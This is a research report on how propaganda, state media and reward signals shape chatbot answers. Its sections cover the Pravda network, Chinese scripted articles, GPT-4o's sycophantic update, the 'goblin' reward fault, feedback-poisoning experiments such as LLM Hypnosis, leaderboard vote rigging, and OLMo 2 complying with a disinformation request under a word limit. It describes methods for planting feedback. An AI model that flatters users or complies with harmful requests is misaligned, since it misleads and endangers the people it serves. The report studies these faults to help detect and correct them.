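For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, analyzed 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to neutral, biased and malicious questions in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources for 11% of neutral questions, 18% of biased ones and 24% of malicious ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion. One malicious question asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A search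 for such sources will tend to find propaganda even if nobody planted it for AI.

Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. There is plenty of reliable reporting on the subjects of the neutral questions, such as the obstacles to peace in Ukraine, so a data void is a poor explanation for the 11%. The audit recorded which sources the chatbots cited but didn't check whether their answers were false.

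Greene and Shapiro published a much larger audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, in December 2026. They generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Less than 10% of the answers to questions about the propaganda agreed with it, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

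In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked only about data voids and got a much higher figure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. That share includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of its answers, and Claude in about a fifth. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from an unqualified yes to saying there was no evidence.

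A large effect from data voids would explain the difference between under 10% and 70%. But the two audits also counted different things, and GDI had no comparison group of well-covered subjects.

### Search results or training data

NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues tested finished products, most of which could search the web. A false answer could therefore have come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved or from its training. A citation suggests retrieval, but a missing citation doesn't suggest training, because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without citing anything.

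Dates can sometimes show whether a chatbot got an article from training or from search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 for the false story about the Trump effigy, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. As in the rabies case, that is too soon for the article to have been in the training data, so the chatbot must have found it through search.

The models of early 2025 had probably learned little from Pravda's English articles. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held only 37 of these articles in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share, since the archive adds roughly two billion pages a month, but the articles could matter on subjects that few other pages cover.

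Pravda content may also reach chatbots through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported 1,907 links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, mostly in Russian and Ukrainian. If editors based text on those sources, blocking every Pravda domain would not remove that text.

A page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data, because developers filter the archive first. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles to see whether the model would continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. But it could not reproduce articles from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab could not properly test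 Pravda this way because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared.

### Tests that would separate them

The easiest way to tell whether a claim came from the model's training data or from search is to repeat the question with search turned off. The claim has to predate the model's training cutoff, though, or the model could not have learned it in training.

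Researchers can run downloadable models without search. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three versions adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. A Ukrainian-oriented version was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. All four models had the same base, so the differences came from the later adaptation. A model's handling of Russian claims can evidently change for reasons unrelated to the Pravda sites.

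To test whether the articles affected a model through its training, researchers could compare versions trained before and after the flood of articles, again with search off. Because newer versions differ in many other ways, researchers would also need to test both versions on similar false claims that Pravda never published. If the share of claims the model repeats rose from 4% to 12% for Pravda's claims and from 4% to 11% for the others, the network would explain little of the increase.

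A better but far more expensive test is to train the same model with and without the network's pages. The Latvian company Tilde has trained only the version without them. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, which covers 34 European languages and whose training data excluded the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites. Tilde also removed Russian-language documents on topics such as war, geopolitics and history, about 5% of the Russian total. It could not afford to train versions for comparison and did not test the model for political bias, so the effect of the filtering is unknown. A comparison would also have to separate the two filters, because the second removed ordinary Russian writing along with propaganda.

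For retrieval, the simplest test is to remove the suspect pages from the search results. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion list, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to detect a modest effect, but the listed sites were clearly not the only source of the claims. In May 2025, Sadeghi had similarly found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian claims from other propaganda sites.

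Pravda's articles are copies, so a test of the network's own influence would have to remove its pages first and then every other page that makes the same claim. If the false answer remains after the first step and disappears after the second, propaganda caused it, but the chatbot would have given the same answer if the Pravda network had never existed.

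## Chinese state media in training data

Chinese state media are a clearer case of coordination than the Pravda network, and researchers have traced their text further into AI models. The Chinese government sends newspapers scripted articles, and 30 or more papers sometimes print the same text on the same day. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether this text has made commercial chatbots more favourable to the Chinese government in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Outsiders can't remove the articles from ChatGPT's training data and retrain it, so the researchers combined six studies, none of which is conclusive on its own.

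### Matching five-word sequences

The researchers began with the roughly 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. They compared these pages with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had attributed to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They split each text into overlapping sequences of five words and scored each pairing of a page with an article by cosine similarity, the measure used earlier to compare accounts by the links they share.

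Suppose a script reads "all villages must protect the wheat harvest this year" and a web page reads "officials said all villages must protect the wheat fields". Each has nine words and therefore five sequences. They share two: "all villages must protect the" and "villages must protect the wheat". If no sequence repeats within a text, the formula is:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the first text × sequences in the second)

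In this example, the score is 2 ÷ √(5 × 5), or 0.4. A paraphrase such as "every village has to look after its wheat" would score 0, so the method detects copied wording but not copied ideas.

Waight and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among the pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% showed copying, and the other judged that 95% did. The matches covered 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about that rate, but pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at rates between 3% and 24%.

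*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, describes this material as 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares pages on any site that share wording with state media to pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for Wikipedia's wording, the ratio fell to 12.

Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked state outlets would miss most of them. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, which the researchers think is mainly because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet.

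### What commercial models remember

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, and they may have filtered these pages out. Waight and colleagues therefore ran a memorisation test, like the one DFRLab ran on Llama 3.1. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and 993 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the model's ending with the real one. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of characters added, deleted or replaced to turn one ending into the other was less than 40% of the longer ending's length.

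The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. Official language is repetitive, but guessing is a poor explanation for this result because the state phrases were harder to guess. In a sample of 9.5 million web pages, 6% of the state openings had only one ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings.

The models could still have learned these phrases from other sites that used them. The researchers therefore took one three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. At least one model came close to the original ending for 37 passages, or about 0.6%. This suggests that some complete state articles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how many. Some of these 37 passages are also formulaic. One comes from a report of Xi's condolence message to Vladimir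 Putin after a plane fire in Moscow, and a model trained on similar messages might produce much the same words.

### Adding the articles to a model

A model can memorise a government's slogan without becoming more favourable to that government, so Waight and colleagues tested for an effect on opinions. They gave extra pretraining to copies of Llama-2-13b, a downloadable Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted Chinese newspaper articles matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers.

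After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After training the copies on 64,000 examples, the researchers asked each model in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no but described the political system as a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

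This experiment reverses the usual counterfactual test by adding the suspected cause instead of removing it. It shows that scripted articles can change a model's answers, and that they do so more than other news on similar topics.

The effect could be very different in size in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, and text used later in training tends to have more influence. In the 80% figure, a slightly warmer answer also counts the same as a complete reversal. The language of later training also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned every copy on English instructions so that it could answer questions, and the effect was smaller when they used Chinese instructions instead.

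### Chinese and English answers

The extra training affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English. If commercial models had learned from the same material, they should show a similar difference. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

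Results for individual questions varied around that average. On many of the other questions, the assistants clearly preferred one answer, sometimes the Chinese one and sometimes the English one. Language therefore affects answers about other countries too, though not consistently in one direction.

The researchers then used AI models as judges so they could test more chatbots. The answer in Chinese was more favourable for between 69% (Claude Sonnet) and 88% (Claude Opus) of questions about China. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

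Some of the researchers' questions were blunt, such as whether Xi is a dictator, and might have produced an unusual difference. But the difference also appeared in another of their studies, which used 952 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. This makes it more likely that ordinary users encounter the slant, but adds little evidence about its cause.

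### Thirty-seven countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's control of the press could affect much of the writing in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English.

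The published studies tested models that are now old, but Good Authority reports that the researchers repeated the audit with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same pattern.

A correlation across countries can't identify the cause by itself. Turkmenistan and Norway differ in much more than press freedom, including how much people write online and how well models handle their languages.

### Other explanations

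People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English. The Llama experiment partly supports this, because even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model's answers more favourable. But if patriotism were the whole explanation and equally common everywhere, answers in Norwegian should favour Norway as much as answers in Turkmen favour Turkmenistan. Instead, in the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were no more favourable than answers in English, and were sometimes less so.

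A model might also be more polite in some languages, whatever the subject. To check, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the languages of the 37 countries. The relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, so general politeness can't explain the original relationship.

The developers' choices are harder to rule out. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can't easily separate these influences. American companies have no obvious reason to make their chatbots praise the Chinese government in Chinese. But if they train their models to give balanced political answers mainly in English, answers in other languages may stay closer to the web text the models first learned from. The slant would then come from state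 media in that text and persist because post-training did less to correct it in Chinese.

A model made in China may also favour China because its developer was obeying the law. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions. That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from state media in the training data and how much from the developer's efforts to obey the law.

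The six studies also can't separate the effect of scripted articles from that of censorship. A government that orders praise usually deletes criticism as well, and either could make a model more favourable to that government. A developer who filtered out every scripted article still couldn't restore the criticism that censors removed.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. This is a good argument that state control contributes to the slant, but it gives little indication of how much. A developer could find out by training small models with and without the matching pages, as suggested for Pravda. Because only 1.64% of the Chinese pages matched, the model trained without them would still have plenty of Chinese text to learn from.

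### Coordinated, but for human readers

A government coordinated these articles in order to influence people. Most of the scripted ones appeared before ChatGPT existed, and Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on models was unintentional. Whether the articles count as manipulation depends on the definition:

| Text | Origin: did a group coordinate it? | Intent: did the group want to change a model? | Effect: did it move answers the group's way? |
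|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese scripted articles | Yes | No evidence | Probably |
| Official vaccine schedules | Yes | No evidence | Probably |
| The posts about the polluted lake, which chatbots ignored | Yes | Yes | No |

Defining manipulation by a text's origin would count the scripted articles, but also the vaccine schedules that health authorities publish. In a smaller study of 41 such schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that these also influence AI models. This definition is also hard to apply to copies. The machine manufacturer's website may contain a government phrase that nobody told the company to use.

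Defining manipulation by its effect has the same problem with vaccine schedules, and it would also leave out failed attempts to corrupt a model. The definition is still useful to developers, who may want to correct a slant regardless of intent.

This report defines manipulation by intent, so the scripted articles count as ambient data, like the fan club's film reviews. If a future directive required newspapers to print an article so that chatbots would learn from it, that article would be manipulation, even though an identical one from 2015 would not be. An investigator would need to see the directive to tell the two apart.

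### State media from 136 countries

Lists of scripted articles are rare, so comparing many countries requires a simpler method. In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues released WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, with their paper *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They found the articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training datasets, by searching for the web addresses of known state outlets. Common Crawl saved some articles repeatedly, and removing the duplicates leaves 58 million.

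These outlets include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as ones whose content a government controls. Their share of all pages varies enormously by language:

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

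Government-controlled outlets therefore supply about 10% of all Uyghur pages. State media of both kinds supply only 0.2% of Chinese pages, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The figures are compatible because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while text matching also finds copies elsewhere. About 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, although the two studies used different lists of sites.

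Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Training data can therefore tilt towards controlled media even if no government publishes more. Part of the rise depends on the researchers' decision to apply the 2025 outlet labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds made up less than 1% of English pages throughout.

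Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. When the models could retrieve a country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The answers differed most between languages when a model had only English-language articles from the country whose language the question was in. Giving the models articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent.

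Retrieving state media also reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and increased it in 2. Li and colleagues treat this as a loss of accuracy, though Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for a disputed border.

This is good evidence that the articles caused the change, but the set-up was artificial. The models could read only state media, while a real search would usually return other sources too. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were also old. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

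## ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins: faults traced to rewards

The researchers who studied Chinese state media couldn't see how developers had trained the commercial chatbots they tested. OpenAI knows how it trained ChatGPT, and it has published accounts of two faults it traced to rewards, the scores that steer a model during post-training. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. From November 2025, OpenAI noticed its models mentioning goblins more and more often. OpenAI did not blame a campaign by users for either fault, but experiments show that people can plant feedback too.

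### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version praised people too much and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

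OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May 2025, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs ratings had probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

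Restoring the old version removed all these changes at once. This is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an "early assessment" and did not report training a version without the new reward.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

Meta has published both the method and the missing comparison for a similar reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward based on the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Users give a heart to about one answer in 1,000. The researchers collected a million answers, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a model to predict how likely an answer was to get one. They then had a chatbot write four answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest predicted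 score. They used other rewards for helpfulness and safety.

They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes to people who weren't leaving, though nobody who tapped a heart was trying to teach it that. The three versions were otherwise identical, so comparing them is a full counterfactual test, and it shows that the heart reward caused the extra goodbyes.

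### How training amplifies a mild preference

A small preference shared by many raters can produce a large change in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. In a common type of reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. In an idealised form of training, the probability of each answer changes in proportion to e^(strength × score), where strength measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If all flattering answers have one score and all honest answers another, this gives:

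odds of flattery after training = odds before training × (odds that raters prefer flattery)^strength

Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25) and raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). With a strength of 1, the odds of flattery rise to 0.375, or 27% of answers, and with a strength of 5, they rise to 1.9, or about 65%. This increase doesn't require the raters to know one another or feel strongly about flattery.

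Shapira and colleagues also tested some publicly available reward models. They used factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several responses from a model, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others. OpenAI's own reward may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a reward can encourage flattery on many questions even if it usually favours the truth.

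The thumbs ratings are ambient data if users simply pressed the button for answers they liked. Turning those ratings into a reward, and choosing how much weight to give it, was a change by the developer, OpenAI. If OpenAI's explanation is right, both the ratings and that change contributed to the flattery.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

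OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged flattery. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found the version, known internally as "HH", too "sycophantic" and had warned against releasing it. HH had won the A/B test because users returned more often. The tone team's written comments from before the release might show which account is right.

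*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an essay about the incident, compares an A/B test to a training step, because the company keeps a change only if user metrics improve. Users' taste for flattery can therefore shape a chatbot even if it is never trained on thumbs ratings. If an investigator removed only the thumbs reward, some of the flattery might remain.

The A/B test is also evidence against a campaign. If a small group had planted the thumbs ratings that made ChatGPT flattering, other users would have had no particular reason to like the result. The evidence is strongest if OpenAI chose the test users at random, but it did not say whether it had.

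### The goblins

The goblins were a harder fault to notice because one "little goblin" in an answer does no harm. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked staff to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

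The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where in ChatGPT the words appeared. Users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and one of them, "Nerdy", accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 27 times its 2.5% share of responses.

The contrast with the rest of ChatGPT is even greater. Suppose 100,000 responses contain 300 mentions of goblins. Nerdy accounts for 2,500 of the responses and 200 of the mentions, a rate of 8 mentions per 100 responses. The other 97,500 responses contain 100 mentions, or about 0.1 per 100. The Nerdy rate is about 78 times as high.

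This counts against the idea that the model simply picked up a fashion for goblins from the internet. All the personalities would have drawn on the same training text, so Nerdy should have produced about 2.5% of the mentions, or roughly 8 of the 300.

But other causes would produce a cluster too. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead it to mention goblins without any special reward. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. Asking the same ordinary questions under every personality would rule out users' choice of subjects as the cause, but not the prompt.

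The concentration of goblin mentions in ChatGPT's Nerdy personality does not rule out a coordinated group. Members of such a group could all have selected Nerdy and given a thumbs-up to every answer that mentioned a goblin. If OpenAI had used those ratings to train the personality, the mentions would have been concentrated there too.

### Finding the reward

OpenAI identified the reward with the help of Codex, its coding agent. The company took answers that the model had produced for the same task during training and compared the scores of those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the scores of those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been around half.

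The 76.2% figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, or whether the words themselves raised them. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and scoring it again.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. The company tracked the words during training and found that their use increased by almost the same proportion with and without the prompt. The habit the model learned with the prompt had apparently spread to other settings.

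OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers made this worse. Staff searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, though most mentions of frogs were justified. A model that learns from such examples uses the words more, and its answers can then become examples for further training.

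OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop doesn't show that the reward was the cause, because the withdrawal also removed the playful prompt. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting, so the Nerdy prompt can't explain all of them. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The instruction, printed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

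For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. If the goblins disappear, nobody will know which change was responsible. OpenAI did not report a full counterfactual test, which would require training two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, but otherwise identically. Training two more copies the same way, with the creature-word examples filtered out, would show how much the recycled answers added.

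Removing the whole reward would also make the model less playful, so a more precise test would remove only the part that favours creature words. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with very small models. One model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a second model, the judge, scored them after being made to favour a particular animal. In 17 of 46 set-ups, the first model's own preferences shifted slightly towards that animal, although it never saw the animal's name. In two of the set-ups, the shift disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges favouring different animals. A reward can therefore pass on a preference that nobody would notice by reading the outputs.

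The Nerdy reward is a convincing explanation even without a full test, because it fits both the cluster and the scores during training. Whether users could have influenced the reward depends on how OpenAI made it. If staff wrote it as instructions for a model that scores answers, users had no part in it. If it used people's ratings, OpenAI would also need to check who gave them.

### Planting feedback

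Someone who wants to change a model through its ratings can usually only ask questions and vote on the answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether that is enough. Their simulated attacker prompts a model so that it sometimes states a falsehood and sometimes the truth, then gives a thumbs-up to the falsehood. They mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and trained models with about 7 billion parameters on the combined data.

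One falsehood was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. With 200 planted examples among 2,000, the model chose the false statement in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In a test with fake financial news, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples and much less on their share of the data, so a large amount of honest feedback may not protect a model.

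The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them planted, the model did not repeat the invented animal or the fake news. With 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, it gave a planted answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of answers, perhaps because the model could already write it. The attack also had an effect under a different training method, DPO, after which the model chose the false statement in multiple-choice questions 11% more often than before training and gave planted content in 5% of open answers.

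Hillel and colleagues showed that planted votes can teach a model a specific false claim, whereas the GPT-4o update produced a general change in tone that people's ordinary preferences can explain. The researchers did not attack a real product, and a company might filter out planted votes. One person could cast all of the votes, so a successful attack isn't necessarily coordinated.

### Telling a campaign from a shared taste

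A company that keeps its rating logs can look for several differences:

| Feature of the ratings | Shared taste | Campaign | Innocent cause of a campaign-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Similar to other users' | Many new accounts | A product launch |
| Timing | Spread over weeks | Bursts | A viral post |
| Prompts | Many subjects | A few, often repeated | A popular question |
| Effect per account | Tiny | Large for a small group | A few very active users |

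The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* should be fairly easy to spot from its prompts, because ordinary users seldom ask a chatbot to choose between the same two statements over and over. People who like flattery, by contrast, will reward it in conversations about many different subjects, such as poems, business plans and arguments with relatives.

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks AI models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates, from simulations, that about a thousand planted votes could change the order of the leading models. The site's developers knew of no actual attempt. The paper proposes calculating how probable an account's votes would be if an ordinary visitor had cast them. The site would flag the account if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary accounts had votes that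 improbable.

In simulations, this caught attackers who always voted for their chosen model and voted at random when it didn't appear. It missed those who followed the public ranking in their other votes. The site could catch them too by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, but this would make the ranking less useful. A 1% threshold also flags about one honest account in a hundred, which is a serious problem if campaigns are rare, as in the earlier bot detection calculation.

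*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a similar check that Chatbot Arena already used, which identified users by their IP addresses. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) points out that attackers can weaken such checks by spreading their votes over several accounts. The company would then have to compare accounts, as researchers did on Twitter.

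An account's whole history is still more useful than a single rating. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a program to recognise offensive messages from labels supplied by users. When half of the simulated users gave mostly wrong labels, the program misclassified 31% of messages, compared with 4% when all users were honest. Removing individual suspicious labels reduced the error rate to 19%, and also removing users who had given too many such labels reduced it to 12%. The benefit of checking each account's history would probably shrink if each account in a campaign rated only one or two answers.

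The filtering raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when simulated users submitted only subtly offensive messages and always marked them as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the program never saw such messages with correct labels.

The company can measure the effect per account by removing the ratings from a group of accounts and seeing what changes. Suppose it has 120 ratings of answers about an obscure product, and 82% of them favour a false answer. Twenty new accounts, all opened in the same week, supplied 100 of the ratings. Without those accounts, 4 of the remaining 20 ratings, or 20%, favour the false answer. If 100,000 accounts had each rated one answer and 60% had preferred flattery, removing any 20 of them would change that figure by less than 0.02 percentage points.

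The company must choose which accounts to remove by their age or timing, not by how they voted, because removing everyone who liked an answer will always make it look unpopular. It can then retrain the reward model without those accounts, which usually takes much less computing than retraining the chatbot. Meta's heart predictor, for example, had 8 billion parameters, while its chatbot had 70 billion. If the retrained reward model still scores the bad answer above better ones, the removed accounts were not needed to produce the fault.

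## OLMo 2: tracing harmful answers to training examples

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's inspection of ChatGPT's rewards, but they can repeat work on OLMo 2, a language model from the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because Ai2 publishes its models' training data and copies of each model saved at several stages of training. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used this data and the saved copies to trace a fault in OLMo 2 to particular training examples, then retrained the model without those examples. They did the work with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

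The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the model complied in 95 of 100 attempts. An earlier copy of the model refused every time, with or without the word limit. Xiao and Aranguri saw a similar jump in compliance across 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, which they took from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. There is no sign that anyone caused the fault deliberately.

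### Preference pairs

The fault appeared during preference training, a part of post-training. Ai2 first trained OLMo 2 on example answers, and the model still refused at that stage. Ai2 then trained it on about 378,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

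For each prompt, Ai2 collected answers from several models in a pool of 20, and GPT-4o scored them against a rubric. Ai2 used the highest-scoring answer as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. If one model obeyed a harmful request while the others refused, its answer could get the highest score if GPT-4o gave enough credit for following instructions. Training on that pair would then reward compliance, although nobody at Ai2 wanted that.

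### Estimating the effect of one example

The most direct way to measure what a pair contributed is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every pair would take 378,000 training runs, and more in practice, because two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a check on a dataset of 1,024 examples. To measure the effects of just 50 of them, the researchers trained one model on the full dataset and 50 models that each left out one example, and did this for each of 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs.

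Influence functions, an idea from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the effect without retraining. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give a formula that amounts to:

influence of example z on behaviour φ = −∇φ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z)

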